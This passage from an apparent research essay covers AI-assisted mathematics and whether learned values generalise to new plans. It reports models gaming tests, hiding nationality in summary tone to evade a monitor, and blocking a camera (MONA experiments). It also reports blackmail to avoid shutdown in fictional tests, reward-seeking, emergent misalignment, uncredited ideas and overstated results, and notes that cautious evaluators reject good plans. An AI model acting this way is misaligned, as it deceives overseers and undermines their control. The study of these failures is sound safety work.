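- "New combination" means that the ingredients are established but their combination or use appears new.
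- "Incremental" means a refinement of an established technique.
- "Unclear" means that the evidence didn't support any of the other grades.

Many families received mixed grades, so Xie gives no totals. Of the first seven families in the survey's list, only two are graded simply "new": the Unique Games proof and a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. One is graded a plain combination, and the other four fall in between.

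The most common pattern across the survey is applying an old method in a new setting. For example, one proof uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a question about an infinite group, and another applies a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to number theory. Xie found no new foundational theory. Liu has a similar impression of current systems in general, saying they work mostly within the "convex hull of known techniques", but admits that this isn't well defined.

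The grades probably overstate novelty. Gupta and Pruthi's experiments showed that language models often fail to find the source of a disguised idea, and a result counts as "new" here if the search finds no source. For some families, the AI relied partly on what it already knew, without a new search. Nobody has independently confirmed the grades. Xie chose the families because they are famous, so they don't represent the release as a whole.

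Xie also tried reusing one of the devices, a lemma in one manuscript that helped to show that certain shallow circuits must be very large. The manuscript's result covered circuits three layers deep, and Xie reports using the lemma to get a similar result for every fixed depth. The lemma is therefore useful beyond its original proof, though it may not be new.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a large family of related functions. It is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

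Alpöge describes the central idea in a short note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Riemann hypothesis has an easier counterpart in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof of that counterpart, by Stepanov, builds a polynomial that vanishes several times over at every point one wants to count. If a nonzero polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at each of N points, then

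N × m ≤ D

so N is at most D/m, and a large m gives a strong limit. Roughly speaking, vanishing m times means that the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives are all zero at the point. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so there was no obvious way to use this method on the original problem.

Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated vanishing with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thinks this suggestion alone will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

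Other mathematicians have not yet had time to judge how new the ideas are. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres reports that Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician closely involved with Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

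The August result that two thirds of the zeros lie on the line is much easier to build on. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) already cites an October paper that raises the proportion of zeros that are both simple and on the line to 67.35%. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line, but it doesn't follow that they are all simple.

In the commentary *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37. The comparison fits Claude's suggestion of √X lifts better than the whole proof. Commentators could see move 37 on the board, whereas Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas from the Lean code will take years. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight and that this one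 does not. Their objection is about what to call the result, since the theorem is true either way.

Alpöge's timeline of the advances leading to the proof begins with a result about determinants that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A new idea from one company's release could therefore become familiar material and contribute to another company's proof within six weeks.

It also answers Gowers's worry about the unit distance result, since this time AI helped to find a proof rather than a counterexample. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Until then, one could suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including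 improving AI.

### Weaker results in open-ended research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After the models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of invention.

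In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting studies.

A second Epoch AI report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. No model met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

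This is almost the opposite of the persistence Bloom admired in the unit distance proof. Part of the difference comes from how tasks were chosen and which results were reported. OpenAI published its successes from 4,000 attempts, while Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. chose their tasks in advance and reported failures too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Riemann hypothesis was an obvious target long before anyone solved it.

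The lack of an exact test doesn't fully explain the difference either. Researchers can measure how much a training method helps, but the models still did badly on Epoch AI's October task. The effort each attempt takes may matter more. A model can drop a failed proof idea after a page of reasoning, but it has to run an experiment to find out that a training method doesn't work. In the November tasks, the models also had to decide what was worth reporting, which a proof checker can't help with.

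These tests are small, and the results depend on the software around the model. Liu's example is the Hartshorne conjecture, a geometry result that mathematicians proved long ago. GPT-6 Astra could not find a new proof even with an expert guiding it. But the same model found one in 20 hours without help when it ran inside Pharos, a system that organises copies of a model like a research group. A similar system might also do better on Epoch AI's tasks.

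### How the models behaved

According to Anthropic, the August result came from a run in which someone had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found the weaker theorem in the attempt. It was sceptical of its finding at first, then offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. People would want a careful colleague to do the same. However, this was only one run, and the account comes from Claude's developer.

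A model that works in Lean could try to cheat by exploiting a bug in the proof checker to pass off a false proof. AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who wrote one of the checkers for the Riemann proof (described in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner 2026), has not seen an agent try to exploit one unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is encouraging, but he didn't count attempts across many runs.

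The models have a worse record on giving credit. Wood points out that OpenAI's unit distance manuscript left out closely related work. Readers would assume that a person who did this didn't know the work, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. Xie found "rediscovery without citation" often enough to list it as a pattern. According to Liu, when OpenAI announced ten other results in August, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Scientific American reports that the mathematician James Maynard praised Anthropic for crediting earlier work, and the article also mentions AI's tendency to present people's results as its own.

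It is hard to say how much of this is dishonesty, because a model may be unable to tell where an idea came from. That explanation is less plausible for the models in Epoch AI's October test, whose write-ups overstated the results of experiments the models had run themselves.

None of the assessments of the most famous results systematically measured the models' conduct. Alon and colleagues read the unit distance model's reasoning for its mathematics, Xie graded devices, and the Lean and Mathlib communities checked code. The communities ran their checks on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, in case the original contained malicious code. This precaution protected the checkers but did not show whether Claude had looked for shortcuts or had hidden failed attempts during the work.

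A model also has few opportunities to harm anyone when it does mathematics. Most of the ways the hospital plan could go wrong have no counterpart in a proof.

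## Whether learned values cover new plans built from familiar steps

Unlike a proof, a hospital plan affects people directly, so it matters whether the model's values cover it. Optimists think they will, because the values people write about are general. Novels, court reports and advice columns describe millions of lies told by salesmen, spouses and governments. A model that learns from them to avoid deceit has presumably learned what deceit is, not just a list of lies. Suppose it proposes a new way to shorten the waiting list, and one step is to tell patients that the hospital has lost their referral. The model should recognise this as a lie, even if no text describes anyone telling it for this purpose.

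The same argument applies to injury and consent. A new plan made of known steps contains only known kinds of action, and the model has learned dispositions about each kind. Its values would therefore still apply when it combines skills into plans that weren't in its training texts.

This argument assumes that the harm in a plan is roughly the sum of the harms in its steps:

harm of plan = h(s₁) + h(s₂) + … + h(sₙ)

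where h(s) depends only on the step s. It also assumes that any harm worth worrying about is large enough to notice in a single step. Both assumptions can be false.

### Forty small risks

Suppose the hospital plan has 40 steps, and the hospital rejects any step with more than a 5% risk of seriously harming a patient. Each step has a 1% risk, independent of the others, so all 40 pass. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is

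1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

To keep the risk of the whole plan below 5%, the hospital would have to limit each step to about 0.13%.

The total risk also depends on how the steps' risks are related. If the 40 steps can only go wrong all together, because of a single faulty forecast, the risk of any harm is 1%, but the harm would be much worse. If no two steps can go wrong together, the risk is 40%. Someone who looks at one step at a time can't tell which case applies.

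In this example, each step carries some of the risk. Other harms don't show up in any single step. Suppose the plan postpones a likely canceller's operation by two weeks, a minor inconvenience, and the patient agrees to the new date. Two weeks later the patient still has no car, so the forecast again marks them as likely to cancel. After ten rounds they have waited an extra 20 weeks, although no step delayed them by more than two. A model that checks each step for deceit, injury and lack of consent would find none of them.

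Separate AI systems can create the same problem. Plaut notes that agents can cause harm by interacting even when each one behaves safely on its own. For example, three hospitals might each plan to borrow surgeons from the other two on busy days. Each plan is sensible by itself, but all three fail if the hospitals are busy on the same day.

An optimist can reply that people also have words for harms that come from a pattern of actions, such as discrimination and harassment. In many countries, it is a crime to split a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule, although each deposit would be legal by itself. Texts about such cases could teach a model to look for patterns. This is a good reply, but it requires the model to examine more than the individual steps.

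### Steps, plans and outcomes

To check the steps of a plan, a model needs to recognise harmful kinds of action. Its training text contains plenty of examples, and the model can check steps while the plan is under way. Such a check would catch the lie about lost referrals but miss the repeated postponements.

Checking the whole plan is harder because the model has to consider all the steps together, add up small risks and detect when one step changes the effect of another. It also has to check the right measures. For example, a plan might shorten the average wait but lengthen the longest one, and a model that only calculates the average would miss the problem.

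Checking predicted outcomes requires forecasting how people will respond, such as how many of the postponed patients will give up on their operations. A disposition to be fair isn't enough to make this forecast accurate. A model could care a great deal about fairness and still approve the plan because it wrongly expects everyone to keep waiting. Another model could correctly predict that 300 patients will give up, but count this as a success because the list gets shorter.

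People can do these checks instead of the model, but they need to see what it is doing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A manager who reads such a model's written reasoning may find a justification for each step but nothing about how the steps work together.

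Training a model against a check is also risky. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that learns to make money using a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware. A basic scanner would probably detect the malicious code. But if developers use RL to penalise the agent whenever the scanner detects something, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

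### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this kind of problem multi-step reward hacking. They define it as a strategy that needs at least two of its steps to get the high reward. Their method is meant to prevent training from producing such strategies, even when nobody can detect them.

In ordinary RL, training chooses an action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + …

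so an early step gets credit for the rewards that later steps earn. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximises only

immediate reward + approval

for the current step. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on, made without seeing what actually follows. A step that sets up a trick therefore gets no credit when the trick works, unless the overseer foresaw the result and approved of it.

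Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, the model could write ten tests with isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

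In the second setting, the same kind of model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Models trained with ordinary RL scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise because the models had encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary favourably described her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, but said she had very little money left over when she was English. Changing the nationality label without changing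 the right answer greatly reduced the RL models' performance but not the MONA models', which scored about as well as they could without using nationality.

In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally gave the monitor's score the wrong sign, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, and still hid it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model already tended to avoid the subject before RL. If so, its earlier training had taught it not to mention nationality, but this didn't stop it from discriminating by nationality over two steps.

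The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent didn't. Adding random errors to the overseer's estimates made the agent worse at the task, but there was usually still some planning horizon at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

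These experiments varied the actions that training encouraged. Within each setting, both methods used the same tasks and the same feedback on each step, so input shift in the original tasks can't explain why the two methods led to different strategies. But the experiments tested incentives rather than values. The MONA models might have been just as willing to hide nationality if training had rewarded it. The language-model tasks also had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three settings to make cheating possible.

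### What MONA costs and what it misses

The overseer has to predict consequences rather than observe them. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in which a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, and approval depended on the resulting decision. The hidden signals returned because the frozen copy also responded to the summary's tone. Using a better forecaster can cause a similar problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly bet on a high score and never mention why.

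The safest version approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have carried out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer to have the overseer estimate how useful the step will be if the agent continues. They prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the step, a MONA agent that optimises perfectly does at least as well as the expert, so it can do better than an imitator.

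An agent trained with MONA will usually get less reward than one trained with ordinary RL, and some of that difference is a real loss of performance. MONA discourages harmful plans, but also brilliant ones that nobody understands. AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because experts couldn't see its advantages in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider the risks small enough to handle by monitoring for reward hacking and correcting it.

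Whether MONA would help with the hospital plan depends on what counts as a step. If the model writes the whole plan in one reply, the plan is a single step, and MONA gives no protection against a plan that merely looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The hospital might then approve the cancellation forecast first, then the double-booking, then the new dates. With steps this small, MONA would remove the incentive to set up a trick in one step and exploit it in another. But an overseer who considered each step separately could still approve every step without adding up the 40 risks of 1%.

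### How far good behaviour carries

MONA limits what a model learns to do. Other researchers have tried to give models values that apply in situations very different from their training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude as an agent in fictional scenarios where it had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, Claude was about to be shut down and had found out that the engineer responsible was having an affair.

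Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, which reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens.

A different dataset worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. The model trained on the rewritten advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on situations like the tests hadn't reduced misbehaviour on separate audits.

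In this experiment, the tests differed from the training in both inputs and actions. The model learned from conversations in which it wrote advice, and the tests put it in an office where it read emails and used tools. The training therefore affected more than the kind of answer found in the training data, which supports the optimistic case. But blackmail is a very old idea, and the tests made the opportunity for it obvious, so they didn't require the model to notice something wrong with a plan that nobody had seen before.

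The advice training seems to have changed what the model did about a harm it could already identify. One model that went ahead with the blackmail had written that its action "could be considered blackmail". After the training, a model in the same situation considered blackmail, called it manipulative and unethical, and decided to accept the shutdown. This change wouldn't help much with the postponed patients if the model never noticed them.

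Kutasov and colleagues also varied the input while keeping the available actions the same. In a research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Both the inputs and the kind of action again differed between training and testing.

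Examples of good behaviour can also fit more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The researchers varied this earlier training rather than how familiar the actions were. The result still matters for new plans, because two models that agree about every familiar case could disagree about whether to keep postponing the same patient.

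For well-known kinds of misbehaviour, fixes often carry over to new inputs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer conversations. These tests mainly varied the inputs, since they looked for kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already knew how to measure.

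Lindsey, who wrote the December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is his overall judgement rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from unfamiliar actions. It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their most obvious approach barely worked and they found the better ones by trying many datasets.

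### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Both the inputs and the actions changed between training and testing, because the training consisted of programming tasks and the tests included open questions about other subjects.

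The same researchers also tried training in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still wrote insecure code, but the training didn't produce the broad change. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the action meant, not just from the code. This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that learned dispositions can depend on general features such as deceit.

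Good behaviour might spread in the same way. In Qureshi's summary of an interview, Evans suggests that narrow good training could lead to "emergent alignment", and Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset may be an example. It is harder to explain why 10,000 examples of good behaviour did so little. They may have taught little about values because an AI can pass up a chance to blackmail someone for many reasons, including not having thought of it. An explanation such as "I shouldn't exploit someone who has no good alternative" could also apply to a patient with no car.

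Evans has also found a subtler problem in ordinary models. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Only a detail of the input changed, and any one of the estimates might have seemed reasonable. As with the loan summaries, researchers could see the bias only by comparing several answers.

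### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary how new a model's plan is while keeping the request fixed. The loan study comes closest, because the two training methods led to different strategies for the same applications. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't measure how new the strategies were, and they also changed the incentives.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model the hospital manager's request many times, each time with a different plan already written as the start of the model's answer. Some plans would be standard, and others would be combinations that the base model almost never proposes. Every plan would include the same harm, such as much longer waits for people with insecure jobs. The researchers would let the model finish each answer and count how often it pointed out the problem or changed the plan. With 200 plans of each type, they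 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that rate from 90% for standard plans to 80% for unusual ones.

They would also need to ask the model who would wait longest under each plan. If it objected less often to the new plans because it got this question wrong, it would have failed to understand them. If it correctly answered that people with insecure jobs would wait longest and still recommended the plan, the problem would be its values.

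## Whether values or abilities extend further into new territory

A model may recommend a harmful new plan because it failed to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and recommend the plan anyway. Researchers disagree about which failure to expect as models take on less familiar work. A model whose abilities carry over better than its values will keep finding plans that work after its good dispositions have stopped applying. If its values carry over better, it will recognise a bad plan even in fields where it can't yet plan well.

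### Soares's case for abilities

In 2022 Soares predicted that some AI would eventually become very capable in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour would not extend to those fields. He called this a "sharp left turn".

Soares's reason is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as counting apples and counting sheep both teach arithmetic. An AI that learns these lessons falls into what he calls an "attractor well", where its skills apply almost everywhere. But those skills can serve almost any goal, so the goal is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls it towards what people want.

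Byrnes quotes a related argument from Yudkowsky that "reality hits back" at mistaken beliefs but not at mistaken values. If the hospital's model forecasts cancellations badly, operating theatres stand empty and the model can learn from that data. But the theatres may still be full if the model neglects patients who have no car, in which case that data wouldn't reveal the neglect.

Soares illustrates his argument with an invented company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. When it later becomes far more capable, its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But its training to accept removal fails, because shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal and the AI can now work this out.

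The CoinRun agent fits this account, since it still ran and jumped skilfully while ignoring the moved coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of failure across over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar test environments. They say RL agents commonly pursue unintended goals outside the training distribution.

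KataGo, a Go program, is a counterexample to the claim that abilities extend further than values. Ring attacks defeated its abilities while its goal stayed the same. Feedback only corrects mistakes in situations that come up, and KataGo's games against itself rarely produced those rings. People can also correct some mistakes about values, as when patients complain about a hospital or regulators investigate it.

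It is hard to say what AI's progress since 2022 implies for Soares's prediction. He wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the levels. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's part in that proof might count as passing such a level, since no one has reported that Claude's good behaviour collapsed as it got better at mathematics. But mathematics gives a model few chances to harm anyone, and Soares was mainly thinking of abilities that could reshape the world.

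Soares also said in advance that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because an AI can understand human values without acting on them. The distinction is reasonable, but it rules out much of the evidence that other people find encouraging. He acknowledges that people who doubt his view will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient.

### The case for values

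One of five reasons optimists give for expecting the opposite is that judgement seems easy to train. Developers often make a reward model by adding a small component to an existing language model, which takes far less work than training the language model. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do, presumably because people write about their values so much.

However, the added component can be small because the underlying language model does most of the computation, so its size is weak evidence about whether judgement is easier than ability. The reward models that Gao and colleagues tested also became unreliable once training searched for high-scoring answers. A model can judge typical answers well and still misjudge those that a search selects.

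Optimists draw two of their reasons from human life. Small children know what they want long before they can get it, even in new situations, which suggests that values develop early and easily. Optimists also say that most adults' problems come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and that few come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one.

The point about children shows that having preferences is easy, but a toddler who knows she wants a biscuit doesn't necessarily want what her parents want. The point about adults seems too generous, because slaveholders judged slavery acceptable for centuries even though they could see what it did to people.

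The fourth reason is that checking a result is often easier than producing it. The fifth is that an evaluator can be cautious and reject a plan it isn't sure about, whereas an agent that isn't sure how to carry out a plan still has to find steps that work.

Most of these reasons concern whether an AI can recognise a good outcome. Soares largely accepts that it can, but doubts that this ability will determine how the AI acts. An optimist must also explain how developers can make good judgement control a model's actions, and nobody fully understands how training does this. The rule about rejecting doubtful plans is the most useful of the five reasons because it suggests a way to build a safer system, though it has a clear drawback.

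### The cost of rejecting doubtful plans

Suppose an evaluator estimates how much a plan would help the hospital, on a scale where 0 means no change. A good plan is worth 3 and a harmful one is worth −3. The evaluator's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar plans and 3 for unprecedented ones. A simple rule accepts any plan with an estimate above 0. A cautious rule requires an estimate more than two standard deviations above 0, which means above 2 for a familiar plan and above 6 for an unprecedented one.

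| Plan | Chance of acceptance, simple rule | Chance of acceptance, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and good | 99.9% | 84% |
| Familiar and harmful | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| Unprecedented and good | 84% | 16% |
| Unprecedented and harmful | 16% | 0.13% |

Caution makes the evaluator about 120 times less likely to accept a harmful new plan. It also makes the evaluator reject 84% of the good new plans, although these are as valuable as the good familiar ones. These rejections matter most to people who want to use AI for problems that familiar plans haven't solved. Rejecting a plan can also cause harm. If the evaluator turns down every new plan for the hospital, 3,000 people keep waiting.

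The rule also depends on the evaluator detecting its own uncertainty. If the evaluator treats an unprecedented plan as familiar, it applies the lower threshold of 2, and a harmful plan has about a 5% chance of being accepted. The detectors' weak results in CoinRun suggest that this is a real problem.

Searching for plans that pass makes it worse. If a model generates 1,000 unprecedented harmful plans and the evaluator's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the cautious rule is

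1 − 0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

It is therefore much safer to have the evaluator review a few plans that weren't made to satisfy it than to use its verdicts to train a model with RL.

In the hospital example, each plan had a true value that the evaluator tried to estimate. But in Armstrong's example of an AI chief executive with its semi-sentient teddy bears, more data about human opinion might not reduce the uncertainty, because people haven't yet decided what they think. A cautious evaluator would reject the bears, which is probably right, but it might also have rejected the first heart transplant, which raised unfamiliar questions about when a donor counts as dead.

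Soares thinks that aiming an AI at any goal is harder than choosing the goal. He may be right about the engineering, but the bear example suggests that choosing can be hard too. Two models could agree with people about every familiar case and still disagree with each other about the bears, and nobody could yet say which had generalised correctly.

### Rejecting only dangerous options

Carlsmith's 2025 essay sets a more modest standard for safety, under which a model must reject dangerous options, such as escaping human control or seizing power, but doesn't need exactly the right long-term goals. For example, a model could have an odd idea of the ideal society and still be safe if it reliably turned down every chance to impose that idea.

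This is less restrictive than the cautious rule because it doesn't count novelty as a reason to reject a plan. The hospital's model could propose its overbooking scheme but would have to refuse to disable the logs that let managers see what it had done. If it was mistaken about how to weigh the average wait against the longest one, people could find and correct the mistake later, as long as the model hadn't stopped them.

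It also weakens a common pessimist argument, that a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would pursue them at the expense of everything people value. That argument applies most directly to an AI that people have put in charge of the future. An AI that only does limited work for people can have imperfect goals without causing a disaster, as long as it refuses the dangerous options.

Carlsmith concedes that even this standard is hard to meet, because developers can't safely give a model a real chance to seize power and see what it does. A model might also behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests.

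The required reliability is also high. If AI agents meet a dangerous option a million times a year and refuse it 99.99% of the time, they accept it about 100 times. Most of those attempts might fail or do little damage, but one might do serious damage. A model also can only reject an option it recognises as dangerous. Recognising the danger should be fairly easy when the option is to disable logs, but harder when each step of a plan is harmless by itself and the steps together leave managers unable to run the hospital without the model.

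### How closely people supervise the AI

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different kinds of AI. Optimists tend to picture one that people supervise closely, while pessimists picture one that learns and acts on its own for long periods.

Suppose the hospital's model only proposes plans. Managers examine each plan, a patients' representative comments on it, and developers use their objections in later training. The model then gets feedback on its values as well as its forecasts. Its abilities also can't get far ahead of its values between reviews, because it becomes more capable only when the developers train it.

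Now suppose the model runs the booking system alone for a year and keeps learning from the results. Every unused slot improves its forecasts. It finds new ways to fill the operating theatres and starts to use categories unfamiliar to the managers. Its old disposition to treat patients fairly has to apply to these new methods and categories without any correction. Soares's argument is much stronger here, because the daily results test the model's forecasts but hardly ever test its fairness.

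Today's systems fall between these two cases. Developers still control most training, but people increasingly leave agents to work alone for hours or days. An agent can find many new options in that time even if its weights don't change. Close supervision also works less well when plans are too complicated for supervisors to understand. So the optimistic case depends partly on how people choose to use a model, and competition may push them to supervise it less.

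### Which goals RL strengthens

The argument that values come early and easily from human text is about pretraining, but later RL can change which dispositions control a model's behaviour. One possible result is a reward-seeker, a model that works out what its grader rewards and does that. A grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a test suite or a reward model. A reward-seeker is hard to detect because it behaves identically to a model with helpful values whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

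In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed.

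The documents had to describe both the grader and the users because, in earlier tests with documents about only one, models inferred that the other wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

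Both copies then did programming tasks in which they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. This is how often they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Belief: grader rewards finishing | Belief: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare such rates using log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. The difference is

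early: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) ≈ 0.75

late: ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 4.2

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, this roughly doubled the odds that it would break a promise early in RL and multiplied them by about 68 late in RL. In both late-RL conditions, the model mostly did the opposite of what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted.

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

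A second set of tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew during RL across 14 evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and European law, so the late model hadn't just become easier to influence in general.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on another model, the open model Olmo 3, by comparing versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo's RL may have been too limited or too different to produce the effect. Still, the result suggests that RL doesn't always lead to reward-seeking.

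### Why reward-seeking might spread

RL can make a disposition more common even if no grader checks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(w, z) / (average w)

where w is the success of an attempt, z is 1 if the attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to go together.

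Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts. It succeeds in 60% of those and in 40% of the others, for an average of 42%. The covariance between this trait and success is 0.06 − 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.018. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises by 0.018/0.42, to about 14%. After ten such rounds with the same success rates, the share is about 87%. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during RL. The same process can spread good traits, such as double-checking an answer, if they help the model succeed.

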